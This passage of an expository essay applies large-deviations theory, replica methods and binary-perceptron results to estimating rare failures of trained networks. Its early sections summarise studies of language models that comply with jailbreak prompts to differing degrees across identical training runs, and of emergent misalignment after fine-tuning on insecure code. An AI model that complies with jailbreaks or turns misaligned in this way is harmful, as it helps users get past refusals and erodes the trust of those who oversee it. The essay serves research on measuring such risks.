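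They found the same pattern in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When questions made up 10% of the data, one group of copies scored near 0% because they hadn't learned the answer format, and the rest scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. The distribution of training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak and didn't show the split.

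A larger model sometimes removes the split. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around chance or better on the same data. But in a grammar task where two rules fitted the training examples, three-layer networks scored around 70%, while six-layer networks mostly scored 100% and occasionally 0%. If a run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the relative variance is (1 − p)/p. If one run in ten scored 0 at every network size, the relative variance would stay at 0.11. The split resembles the behaviour of the magnets near their critical point, where the same temperature is above the transition for some samples and below it for others, though Zhao and colleagues did not test for critical behaviour.

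*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence for safety training. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in wording designed to get past a model's refusals. Chang and colleagues took billion-parameter models from 25 datasets, with three pretraining runs (the initial training on general text) per dataset. They put each of these 75 models through the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, they then measured how strongly the rates of compliance on each prompt were correlated, correcting for sampling noise.

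| What two models share | Correlation of compliance rates across prompts | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | Chance that one attack's 10–20 point lead over another reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Dataset only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as using a new dataset did. Reusing the random seed didn't reproduce a model's weaknesses either. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, the correlation between models from different runs was only 0.844. Small differences in how graphics chips carry out the arithmetic were apparently enough to make the models differ almost as much as if the seeds had been different.

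The overall compliance rate was much steadier. A single model's rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.4 percentage points. The overall mean was 53%, so the relative variance was only about 0.004. (These figures come from an automated judge that missed many refusals, and an audit put the true mean nearer 28%.) The spin glass showed the same contrast between a bulk average and its details. A developer who wants to compare datasets still needs several runs, because the datasets' averages also differed by only a few points. Comparing two datasets with one model from each put them in the wrong order 23% of the time.

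The differences showed little sign of disappearing as models grew across the three sizes tested. For the main dataset, a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. All the models came from one family, and today's leading models are far larger.

Work on emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, is harder to interpret. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models to write insecure code, using two seeds for each. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. In those three, the measured effect was still in the same direction for both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, lost 0.99 points on a ten-point alignment scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other, compared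 with training on secure code, and only the second loss was statistically significant. Two seeds per model are too few to tell whether the outcomes split into safe and dangerous models or vary around one value.

Other results are mixed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five copies of each model, further trained on the same data with different seeds, and found that harmfulness scores sometimes varied substantially when the replies were also sampled randomly. By contrast, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to look for alternative outcomes, and found no strong examples of better alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

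All these behaviours are common enough to measure in every model. To learn how much a one-in-10-million failure rate varies between training runs, a developer would need many runs and tens of millions of queries to each model. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of about 15,000 GPU-hours for one pretraining run at 7 billion parameters, so a hundred runs at even that modest size would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours.

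## What does large-deviations theory add?

Typical-case theory gives the value that a quantity has in almost every large system, and large-deviations theory adds how unlikely other values are. In many systems, the probability of a given departure from the typical value shrinks exponentially with the system's size N, and the main task is to find the exponent.

### 900 heads in 1,000 tosses

Toss a fair coin N times and let r be the fraction of heads. Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, starts from the exact count of sequences and shows that for large N the probability of r is roughly

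exp(−N I(r)), where I(r) = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The function I is the rate function. It is zero at r = 1/2, the typical value, and positive everywhere else.

For 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, I(0.9) is about 0.368, so the exponent is −368. The normal curve with the same mean and spread replaces I(r) with the parabola 2(r − 1/2)², which gives an exponent of −320. The normal estimate is therefore too large by a factor of exp(48), or about 10²¹. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid upper bound, but its exponent is also −320.

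Ordinary data would not reveal this error. At 600 heads, more than six standard deviations from the mean, the same comparison of exponents shows that the normal estimate is only about 15% too high. At 700 heads it is ten times too high, but nobody will ever see 700 heads. Corrections that describe ordinary fluctuations can't be extrapolated to the tail either. For example, the next term in the expansion of I around 1/2 describes how ordinary fluctuations depart slightly from a normal curve. Adding it changes the exponent for 900 heads to −354, and the estimate is still a million times too large.

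### Finding the exponent without counting

Counting sequences works for coins but not for most other random variables. Cramér's theorem covers the average S of N independent copies of any random variable X with light enough tails. It uses the cumulant generating function

λ(k) = ln E[exp(kX)],

where E is the average over X. The rate function is then

I(s) = the maximum over k of [ks − λ(k)].

Half of the proof is an upper bound on the probability that S reaches s. For any positive k, exp(Nk(S − s)) is at least 1 whenever S is at least s, so this probability is at most the average of exp(Nk(S − s)), which is exp(−N[ks − λ(k)]). The k that minimises this bound gives the exponent I(s).

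For the coin, let heads count as 1 and tails as 0. Then λ(k) = ln((1 + eᵏ)/2), and the maximum is at k = ln(s/(1 − s)). For s = 0.9, k is ln 9 and the formula gives 1.9775 − 1.6094 = 0.3681, the same exponent as before.

The Gärtner–Ellis theorem extends this to dependent variables. It replaces λ(k) with the limit of (1/N) ln E[exp(NkS)] as N grows, and requires that limit to exist and to be differentiable in k. Differentiability matters when outcomes fall into groups. In an example from Touchette, a single coin toss sets Y to +1 or −1, and S is Y plus the average of N standard normal variables. Values of S near zero have a probability of about exp(−N/2), but the formula gives an exponent of zero everywhere between −1 and +1. If training runs split into two groups, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the same calculation could fail to show that results between the groups are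 exponentially rare.

### Tilting

The other half of the proof uses exponential tilting, which multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(NkS) and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With k = ln 9, tilting makes each head nine times as likely relative to a tail, so the fair coin becomes one that lands heads 90% of the time. For the tilted coin, 900 heads is the most likely result, with a probability of about 4.2%.

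Each sequence with 900 heads is exp(368) times as likely under the tilted coin as under the fair one. The probability of 900 heads with a fair coin is therefore 0.042 × exp(−368), or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶². The general method is to choose k so that the rare value becomes typical, calculate its probability under the tilted distribution, and convert back. Importance sampling uses the same conversion. Reward training can also act as a tilt on a language model's replies.

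### A rare event usually happens in its least unlikely way

Sanov's theorem applies to whole distributions. Roll a die N times and record the share of rolls that show each face. If the true probabilities are p, the probability that the recorded shares come out close to some other distribution q is roughly exp(−N D), where

D = Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ)

is the KL divergence of q from p. This gives the KL divergence a concrete meaning: it measures how hard it is for samples from p to look like samples from q.

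Suppose 1,000 rolls of a fair die average 4.5 instead of 3.5. Many different sets of shares have that average, each with its own exponent, and the set with the smallest D dominates the probability. Touchette shows that this set is always a tilted version of the original distribution. For the die, the shares of the faces from one to six are about 5%, 8%, 11%, 17%, 24% and 35%, with an exponent of −178. Half threes and half sixes would also average 4.5, but with an exponent of −1,099. If we learn only that the average was 4.5, we can therefore be almost certain that the shares were close to the tilted ones, a result called the conditioning principle.

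Developers could use the principle to predict what failures look like as well as how often they happen. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, with probabilities exp(−0.016N) and exp(−0.020N). At N = 1,000, the first accounts for 98% of failures. Fixing it would cut the failure rate about 56-fold, but the remaining failures would be of the second kind, which the developer might never have seen.

### Rare instances from a finite number of replicas

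In a disordered system, the instance itself can be unusual. Theorists normally use the replica method to find the typical instance, but it can also give the probability of unusual ones. The method starts from the average of Zⁿ over instances, where Z is the partition function and n is the number of replicas. Since Zⁿ = exp(n ln Z), this average is the generating function of ln Z, with n in place of k.

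Let φ(n) be (1/N) ln E[Zⁿ]. *Role of the Finite Replica Analysis in the Mean-Field Theory* (2015) shows how to convert φ(n) into a rate function. The instances that dominate E[Zⁿ] have ln Z/N equal to the slope φ′(n), and their rate function is nφ′(n) − φ(n). These are the typical instances in the limit n → 0, and the ones that dominate the annealed average at n = 1. Other positive values of n pick out other instances with an unusually large Z. In the earlier example, where ln Z was normal with a variance of 20, the dominant instances have ln Z about 20n above its mean.

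Parisi and Rizzo (2007), in *Large Deviations in the Free-Energy of Mean-Field Spin-Glasses*, carried out this calculation for a spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other. The random draw is the set of interaction strengths, and the rare event is a sample with an unusually low free energy. They define Φ(n) as −ln E[Zⁿ]/(βnN), where β is the inverse temperature, so that Φ(0) is the typical free energy per spin. For small positive n, Φ(n) differs from Φ(0) only by a term proportional to n⁵. The corresponding rate function is proportional to |Δf|^(6/5), where Δf is the distance below the typical free energy. If the fluctuations were normally distributed, it would be proportional to |Δf|².

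At zero temperature the free energy is the lowest energy that the sample can reach. For small deviations the rate function is about 1.62|Δe|^(6/5), where Δe is how far the energy per spin falls below its typical value of −0.763. A sample of 1,000 spins therefore has a probability of roughly exp(−44) of falling 0.05 below that value. The calculation agreed closely with existing simulation data. It also settled a disagreement with a rival version of the replica calculation, which had predicted that the probability of such samples would fall faster than exponentially with the number of spins.

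Samples with an unusually high minimum energy are rarer than those with an unusually low one, because a low minimum takes only one exceptionally good configuration, while a high minimum requires every configuration to be bad. To calculate this high tail, *Universality and Deviations in Disordered Systems* (2009) has to let the number of replicas go to minus infinity. According to *The mean field theory of spin glasses* (2009), the formulas for the typical value and the low tail are rigorous, while those for the high tail are heuristic. The two tails of one quantity can therefore need different calculations, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

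In learning, a finite-n calculation would describe unusual training runs. Touchette raises a related question about random walks in random environments, asking whether a rare result comes from an unusual walk or an unusual environment. Similarly, AI failures might come from unusual queries to an ordinary network or from an unusual network. If unusual networks dominate the average, a large-deviations result for that average can be correct and still mislead developers about their own network.

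### Random networks before training

The most complete large-deviation theorems about neural networks concern untrained ones. In *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026) study fully connected networks with independent normal weights and hidden layers whose widths grow at least in proportion to N. Only the initial weights are random; the inputs are fixed. As N grows, a typical output stays about the same size, and the rare event is an output of order √N. They prove that the network's outputs over a bounded region of inputs, divided by √N, obey a large-deviation principle with probabilities of the form exp(−N I). Earlier theorems of this kind left out ReLU, the standard activation that sets negative values to zero, or covered only a finite number of inputs.

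The proof works through the network one layer at a time. Given the values in one layer, the next layer's values before activation are normally distributed, and their variance is the mean square of the activations below. Cramér's theorem gives the exponential rate at which the probability of an unusual mean square shrinks as the layer gets wider. The most likely combination of unusual hidden values and unusual output weights that produces an unusual output then determines the rate for that output.

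One hidden layer with no activation function is simple enough to solve by hand. If each of its N values is standard normal, a mean square of v has rate function (v − 1 − ln v)/2, and an output of z√N then costs a further z²/(2v). The total rate function is

the minimum over v of [(v − 1 − ln v)/2 + z²/(2v)].

When z² = 2 and N = 100, the output is about 14 standard deviations from zero. The minimum is at v = 2, where the hidden layer's mean square has doubled, and the exponent is about −65. In the infinite-width limit, the output is exactly normal and v is always 1, so the exponent would be −100. The normal curve therefore gives a probability about 10¹⁵ times too small. Its error was on the safe side for coin tosses, but here it would make a dangerous output look far rarer than it is.

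*Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) extends the theory to convolutional networks, long used for images, as the number of channels grows. It covers both purely random weights and weights drawn from the posterior, the distribution of weights given the training data. The case where the amount of data grows with the network is still open.

None of these theorems gives the failure rate of a particular network. That rate is calculated with fixed weights and random inputs, but *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) points out that research on wide random networks almost always fixes the inputs and randomizes the weights. Macci and colleagues describe large deviations during training as a largely open problem.

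### Where gradient descent ends up

Stochastic gradient descent, the basic algorithm for training networks, repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill on the loss, using a noisy estimate of the slope. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) holds the loss function fixed and treats the noise as random. The noise usually comes from the random choice of examples at each step, which is one part of the training draw. The rare event is a long climb up the loss, which can carry the weights from one valley to another.

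The large parameter is 1/η, where η is the step size. In the long run, the share of time that the weights spend near valley i is roughly proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ/η),

where the energy Eᵢ depends on the cost of the climbs needed to reach the valley. If the noise is normal with the same variance σ² everywhere, Eᵢ is 2fᵢ/σ², where fᵢ is the loss at the bottom. Take σ² = 1 and two valleys whose losses differ by 0.1. At a step size of 0.01, the weights spend about exp(20), or 500 million, times as long in the deeper valley. At 0.02 the factor is only about 22,000.

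If the noise varies from place to place, the weights may spend most of their time in a valley that doesn't have the lowest loss. Suppose one valley has a depth of 1 and a noise variance of 4, and a neighbouring valley has a depth of 0.5 and a variance of 1. In one dimension, the difficulty of leaving a valley is measured by twice its depth divided by the variance, which is 0.5 for the deep valley and 1 for the shallow one. At a step size of 0.05, the weights therefore spend about 22,000 times as long in the shallow valley. Two models with similar losses could then have very different chances of emerging from training because the noise around them differs.

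In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) study how long stochastic gradient descent takes to reach the lowest point. The average number of steps grows as exp(E/η), where η is the step size and E depends on the hardest climb the run may face. They tested this on a two-dimensional function with three valleys in a row, using 500 runs at each of several step sizes. Every run started in the middle valley, with the lowest valley on one side and a trap on the other. The average time depended on the climb out of the trap, even though many runs never entered it, and the slope predicted by the theory fitted the results well. The times formed two clusters, one for direct runs and one for trapped runs.

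This result also limits how useful the long-run distribution is. If reaching the lowest valley takes exp(20) steps on average, halving the step size raises that to about exp(40), or 2 × 10¹⁷ steps. The approximation is most accurate for small step sizes, but with those, real training stops long before it reaches the long-run distribution. A developer who knew the probability of every valley would still need to know which valleys contain dangerous models.

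### Learning as a rare event

*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) uses rare events to predict when a network will learn a task. The rare event is that a network with randomly drawn weights already matches the target function. The paper measures this match by the alignment, the average product of output and target divided by the average squared target. Test error can be low only if the alignment is near 1.

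One model of training gives each random network a weight of exp(−L/(2κ)), where L is its total squared error on the training examples and κ sets how strictly the network must fit them. This reweighting is a form of tilting. With M examples, it can multiply the probability of good alignment by at most exp(Mc/(2κ)), where c is a random network's average squared error per example and is usually of order 1. If a random network has good alignment with probability exp(−E), learning therefore needs at least about 2κE/c examples. For κ = c = 1 and E = 1,000, that is 2,000 examples.

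The exact exponent is usually too hard to calculate, so Rubin and colleagues compare a few ways in which a random network could come to match the target, and pick the cheapest. This is the conditioning principle again, since the least unlikely way predicts what a trained network will look like inside. They apply it to a three-layer network with d inputs and hidden layers of widths N₁ and N₂, learning a cubic function of one direction in the input. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

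| How the network matches the target | Cost |
|---|---|
| Neither hidden layer picks out the relevant direction | d³ |
| Some neurons in the second layer specialise in it | (N₂d)^(1/2) |
| Some neurons in the first layer specialise in it, and the whole second layer responds weakly to the target | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) |

With d, N₁ and N₂ all equal to 100, the value in the top row is about a million and the values in the other rows are about 100. Widening the first layer raises only the value in the bottom row, so at some width the network should switch from specialised neurons in the first layer to ones in the second. In experiments, the number of specialised first-layer neurons grew at the predicted rate, and then the network switched. The method also correctly predicted that the number of examples a small attention layer (a component of language models) needs grows as the square root of its input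 length.

These are impressive predictions for pen-and-paper arguments, though Rubin and colleagues present the method as a heuristic. It predicts how quantities scale but not the constants, it describes networks after very long training, and its lower bound becomes useless when overfitting is severe. It also describes learning a task on average, and a failure on one input in 10 million barely changes either alignment or test loss.

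### Unknown distributions and missing parameters

Calculating λ(k) requires knowing the distribution of X far into its tail, and a sample may not reach far enough. For example, the largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is usually a little under 4. Tilting the sample puts more weight on its largest values, but no choice of k can raise its average to 5, so I(5) can't be estimated from the sample. Assuming a normal distribution makes I(5) easy to calculate, but the accuracy of the result then depends on that assumption.

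This problem is much more serious for prompts than for outputs. Nobody knows the distribution of prompts that users will send, least of all its tail, but a language model computes the probability of every token it might produce. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) can therefore write the tilted distribution of a model's replies explicitly, up to a normalising constant that they have to estimate.

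There must also be a large parameter that makes the event rarer as it grows. If Y in Touchette's example were −1 with a probability of only one in 10 million, that probability still wouldn't change with N. The rate function would be zero at both −1 and +1, so the rare outcome would get the same exponent as the almost certain one. Language models could easily behave like this. If the first few words of a model's reply determine whether it refuses a request, a longer reply doesn't make compliance any rarer, so reply length is the wrong parameter to take to infinity.

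Even with the right parameter, the exponent gives only a rough probability. For exactly 900 heads, exp(−368) is too large by a factor of about 24. That is small compared with the normal curve's error, a factor of 10²¹, but for a developer it could mean 100 failures a day instead of about four. In principle the error can be much larger. A large-deviation principle determines only the limit of −(1/N) ln P, so probabilities of exp(−NI) and exp(−NI − √N) have the same rate function, although at N = 1,000 they differ by a factor of about 5 × 10¹³. Small errors in the exponent also matter. A probability of one in 10 million has a natural logarithm of about −16, and a 10% error in that logarithm changes the probability about fivefold.

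### One big jump

Cramér's theorem fails when X has a heavy tail. Touchette gives the example of a density that falls as a power of the size of X, with an exponent greater than 3. The variance is finite, so the central limit theorem still holds and ordinary fluctuations of the average are approximately normal. But E[exp(kX)] is infinite for every k except zero, and the rate function is zero everywhere because the probability of a large deviation falls only as a power of N.

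Suppose X is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x⁻³, so its mean is 1.5. For the average of 1,000 values to exceed 2.5, their sum must be more than 1,000 above its expected value. That is more than 36 standard deviations, which has a probability of around 10⁻²⁹² under a normal approximation. The true probability is about one in a million, because any one of the 1,000 values can supply the whole excess, and each has a chance of about 1,000⁻³, or one in a billion, of doing so.

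When the event happens, the excess is also distributed differently. In the coin example, it was spread over all the tosses, and each had a 90% chance of having come up heads instead of 50%. Here one value is enormous and the other 999 are ordinary. Two jumps of 500 would produce the same excess, but their probability is only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, some 30,000 times smaller than that of a single jump. Doubling the number of values makes the same excess in the average only about four times less likely, whereas with light tails it would roughly square the probability.

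If the harm from AI incidents has a heavy tail, an exceptionally bad year would probably contain one disaster and otherwise look normal. A developer who watched for a gradual rise in small incidents could therefore get no warning.

Heavy tails could also undermine the results on gradient descent. Azizian and colleagues assume that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal curve's. Under that assumption, a run that leaves a valley most likely does so by climbing out gradually. With heavy-tailed noise, a run could leave in a single jump, and the height of the ridge might then hardly matter.

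## Does training find typical solutions?

Physicists often study training by considering every setting of the weights that fits the training data, giving each the same probability, and working out what nearly all of them have in common. Rubin and colleagues' model of training comes close to this approach when the required fit is strict. The approach describes trained networks correctly only if training is equally likely to reach any of these settings. For one very simple network, the binary perceptron, mathematicians have proved that the probabilities are extremely unequal for a broad class of algorithms.

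### The binary perceptron

A binary perceptron is a perceptron whose N weights are all +1 or −1. Its task here is to memorise M random examples with random labels. Reversing the sign of every input labelled −1 makes +1 the right answer throughout, so the task is to find a weight vector w for which

g·w/√N ≥ κ for each of the M inputs g.

The number κ is the margin, which is zero unless stated otherwise. A solution is a weight vector that meets all M constraints, and a typical solution is drawn uniformly from the solutions of a typical instance. The difficulty depends on the constraint density α = M/N, the number of examples per weight.

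With zero margin, a random weight vector meets each constraint with probability 1/2, so the mean number of solutions is 2^((1−α)N). This annealed average is badly misleading. In 1989, Krauth and Mézard used the replica method to predict that solutions run out at a constraint density α of about 0.833. At α = 0.9 and N = 1,000, the mean is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, yet almost every instance has no solutions. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, credit a computer-assisted proof from 2026 with closing the last gap in proving this prediction.

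### Why a typical solution is isolated

If a vector w of N = 1,000,000 weights satisfies 500,000 constraints, flipping one weight changes each sum g·w only slightly. For normally distributed inputs g, the flip breaks a given constraint with probability 2/(π√N), or about 0.0006, so it breaks about 318 of the 500,000 on average. The chance that it breaks none is about exp(−318). Even with a million weights to choose from, the expected number of solutions one flip away is only about 10⁻¹³².

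Flipping k weights breaks about 318√k constraints when k is small, because the changes partly cancel. The number of ways to choose k weights grows faster, but outweighs this effect only when k reaches about 2,000. Any other solution therefore differs from this one in at least about 0.2% of the weights. Physicists call this strong freezing, meaning that for some fixed fraction δ, a typical solution has no other solution within δN flips.

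My calculation would be a proof if it did not pick the solution first and then draw constraints to suit it. 

That procedure produces each instance with a probability proportional to its number of solutions, so it again describes the annealed average. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, explain that this delayed a proof because a typical instance should have exponentially fewer solutions than the mean. Physicists avoided this problem by using the replica method. In 2013 and 2014, Huang, Kabashima and Wong predicted that typical solutions are isolated at every positive constraint density.

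If typical solutions are isolated, they should be hard to find, because an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time would have to land exactly on a solution surrounded by weight settings that fail.

### Simple algorithms succeed anyway

Kim and Roche proved in 1998 that a procedure based on majority votes finds solutions at densities below 0.005. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four simple algorithms that reached densities between about 0.69 and 0.75 in experiments, with running time that grows almost in proportion to input size.

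Baldassi and colleagues then examined the solutions these algorithms found. Starting from one of them, they flipped one weight at a time and kept only the flips that led to another solution. These walks could change a sizeable fraction of the weights, which would be impossible from an isolated solution. The number of solutions around the starting point also grew exponentially with N. The algorithms were evidently finding solutions that the standard count had missed.

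### Counting solutions by their neighbours

To find these solutions on paper, Baldassi and colleagues changed the distribution. Let 𝒩(w, d) be the number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction d of the weights. In place of a plain count, they calculated

the sum over all solutions w of 𝒩(w, d)^y.

At y = 0 every solution counts equally, and a larger y gives more weight to solutions with many others nearby. Since 𝒩^y equals exp(y ln 𝒩), this weighting is exponential tilting with ln 𝒩 as the score. The average of ln 𝒩, divided by N, is the local entropy.

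Suppose, for illustration, that e³⁰⁰ solutions each have e²⁰ others at distance d, while e²⁰⁰ more crowded solutions each have e⁵⁰. The less crowded solutions outnumber the crowded ones by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. But if we weight each solution by its number of neighbours at distance d raised to the power y, then at y = 5 the crowded solutions have a total weight of e⁴⁵⁰, against e⁴⁰⁰ for the rest. A calculation that describes the bulk of the weight then describes the crowded solutions.

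The replica calculation showed dense clusters at every constraint density below 0.833. Near the centre of a cluster, there are nearly as many solutions as there would be with no constraints. Up to a constraint density of about 0.77, the local entropy rises steadily with distance from the centre. Above that density, the simplest version of the calculation fails, and Baldassi and colleagues speculate that the large connected structure around the clusters breaks up, which would make the clusters hard to find.

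This was a physics calculation, not a proof, but other evidence supports it. Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, used a different analytical method and found that the local entropy breaks down between 0.77 and 0.78. Baldassi and colleagues also built an algorithm that uses the local entropy, accepting or rejecting random changes according to how many solutions lie nearby. It solved instances up to a density of at least 0.65 in almost linear time, while simulated annealing, a standard random search, took exponential time.

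### A cluster that spans the space

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that large clusters of solutions exist and that an efficient algorithm finds them. A cluster is a set of solutions in which any two are connected by changing one weight at a time without leaving the set. They studied the standard perceptron and a symmetric version, which requires |g·w|/√N ≤ κ, with inputs of +1 and −1.

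At low enough density, the symmetric version has a cluster containing two solutions that differ in every weight. The standard version has a cluster containing two solutions that differ in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the weights, where ε can be made arbitrarily small by lowering the density. The algorithm runs in time of order N² and, with high probability, ends in such a cluster.

In the symmetric case, the algorithm first sets most of the weights arbitrarily, then sets the rest in blocks. For each block, it picks the constraints whose running sums are furthest from zero and sets each new weight by majority vote among them, to move the sums back towards zero. Later blocks deal with fewer and fewer constraints. Because most of the weights are arbitrary, Abbe and colleagues can change one of them and recompute the later blocks to get another solution. They then fill in the steps between the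 two solutions, and repeating this produces the cluster.

They also proved that, at any density, nearly all the solutions that satisfy a stricter margin than required lie in clusters whose width is a fixed fraction of N. With a million weights and inputs of ±1, flipping one weight changes g·w/√N by 0.002, so a solution that clears every constraint by 0.1 still satisfies them all after any 50 flips. An isolated solution must therefore barely satisfy at least one constraint.

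### The 2026 theorems

Two groups had proved by 2021 that almost all solutions of the symmetric perceptron are isolated. Its solutions come in pairs, w and −w, and this symmetry keeps the number of solutions close enough to its mean for the calculation above to carry over. The standard perceptron lacks this symmetry, and the question remained open for it until October 2026.

Gong and Li proved strong freezing for both versions, at every positive density and every margin. With probability at least 1 − exp(−c√N), all but a fraction exp(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips. The constants c and δ depend on the density, the margin and the distribution of the inputs. The components of the inputs must be independent draws from a single distribution, which can be any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

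To find the share of solutions with a close neighbour, one has to average a fraction whose denominator is Z, the number of solutions. This was the obstacle, because nobody can control the fluctuations in Z well. Gong and Li replaced the fixed number of constraints with a random one that follows a Poisson distribution, which makes the numbers of constraints of each possible kind independent. For a fixed solution and a nearby weight vector, an extra constraint can only rule the neighbour out, and it can only reduce Z and so raise 1/Z. By a classical inequality, a quantity that falls as constraints are added is negatively correlated with one that rises, so the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. The fluctuations in Z therefore no longer matter, which leaves the earlier comparison between the chance that a neighbour survives and the number of neighbours. Gong and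 Li credit OpenAI's GPT-6 with proposing the Poisson step.

Isolation alone doesn't show that algorithms avoid isolated solutions, since some of them might be easy to find. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, ruled this out for stable algorithms. To test stability, replace the inputs G with

√(1 − η) G + √η G′,

where G′ is a fresh, independent set of inputs. The noise level η goes to zero as N grows, but more slowly than (ln N)/N. At N = 1,000,000, (ln N)/N is about 0.000014, so the noise can be less than 1% of the size of the inputs. An algorithm is stable if, with probability approaching 1, this changes only a vanishing fraction of the weights it returns.

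The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a stable algorithm almost always finds an isolated solution. After a small change to the inputs, its answer barely moves and is again an isolated solution, so a small region around the old answer must contain exactly one solution to the new problem. Isolated solutions are fragile, and any given weight vector in the region solves the new problem with a probability of at most about 1/2, so one can divide the region into two parts that each have a fair chance of containing a solution. Nearby weight vectors tend to satisfy the same constraints, so a solution in one part makes a solution in the other no less likely. Both parts must therefore sometimes contain a solution, which contradicts the claim that the region contains exactly one.

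By this argument, a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. For stable algorithms that almost always find a solution, Gong and colleagues prove that this probability goes to zero. Together with Gong and Li's theorem, this implies that any stable algorithm returns an atypical solution at every density where it succeeds with high probability.

The combined result applies to the standard perceptron with independent, normally distributed inputs. For the symmetric version, the stability argument works only over much shorter distances, below about √N flips. An algorithm that succeeds only half the time could still be finding isolated solutions, though Gong and colleagues hope to rule that out.

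Many algorithms satisfy the stability condition, including Kim and Roche's and any whose output is a polynomial in the inputs of degree well below N/ln N. Gong and colleagues expect several newer algorithms to satisfy it too but have not proved it. The condition excludes some useful methods, such as Gaussian elimination, which solves large systems of random yes-or-no equations even when their solutions are frozen. A small change to the equations can alter its whole answer. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) addresses another class, algorithms that must fix each weight before they see the rest of the problem.

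### How many constraints can an algorithm handle?

Nobody knows the highest density at which an efficient algorithm can find solutions. These are the main landmarks at zero margin:

| Constraint density | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | Limit of Kim and Roche's proof |
| 0.1 | Best proved limit for an efficient algorithm before 2026 |
| 0.327 to 0.367 | Range that contains the exact limit for online algorithms |
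| 0.75 to 0.77 | Best solvers stop working in experiments |
| 0.77 to 0.78 | Local-entropy calculation breaks down |
| 0.833 | Solutions run out |

Jo and Lee found the exact limit for online algorithms. Such an algorithm is given one weight's entries in all M constraints and must set that weight's sign before it is given the next. The running sum of each constraint then behaves like a random walk that the algorithm can steer a little. Each walk gets less steering as the number of constraints per weight, α, grows, because the mean square of the steering can't exceed 2/(πα). If E is the smallest mean square that brings every walk above the margin by the end, the limit is α = 2/(πE). At zero margin, E lies between 1.736 and 1.944. Above the limit, no online algorithm succeeds reliably, however much computing power it has.

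The experiments suggest that an algorithm can do much better if it has access to the whole problem before choosing any weight. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) found exact limits for a class of algorithms that includes many gradient-based methods, but their perceptron result concerns maximising an average score over the constraints, which is less strict than satisfying every constraint.

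The close match between 0.77 and the best experimental results suggests that efficient algorithms fail when the dense clusters break up. The evidence from the symmetric perceptron is more complicated. *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (Barbier, 2026) counts long paths of neighbouring solutions, again using physics methods. At a margin of 1, these paths disappear at a density of about 0.98, although solutions exist up to about 1.82. Yet Abbe and colleagues proved that clusters as wide as some fixed fraction of N exist right up to the higher density. If Barbier is right about where training becomes hard, the existence of a wide cluster isn't enough for training to succeed, because the algorithm also needs a path into it.

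### Rare among solutions, common after training

The plain count correctly predicted that almost all solutions are isolated. It failed to describe training, however, because the algorithms don't draw solutions uniformly. Baldassi and colleagues fixed this with the same mathematical tools by giving more weight to solutions with many neighbours. They knew to use this property because their experiments had already shown that the algorithms' solutions had it. For a large network, a theorist might not know which property to use.

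The proportion of dangerous networks among those that fit the training data does not, by itself, show how likely training is to produce one. In the binary perceptron, solutions with close neighbours make up about one in 10¹⁰⁰ of all solutions, or even fewer, when N is large, yet stable algorithms that reliably succeed find almost no other kind. Training could therefore produce a dangerous network even if such networks were equally rare, or avoid them even if they were the majority. Estimating the risk also requires evidence about which networks training tends to find.

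In the perceptron, training can strongly favour solutions that are rare in a plain count, but the ones it favours are better than average. Baldassi and colleagues also studied examples labelled by a teacher with binary weights. Typical solutions are isolated there too, and so is the teacher itself. The solutions that algorithms find make fewer mistakes on new inputs than typical solutions do, and their error rate closely matches the one calculated for dense regions. Barbier similarly finds that connected solutions keep their outputs further from the decision boundaries, which makes them more robust to changes in the inputs. In language models, reward training selects among the model's replies, and the result depends on what the reward measures.

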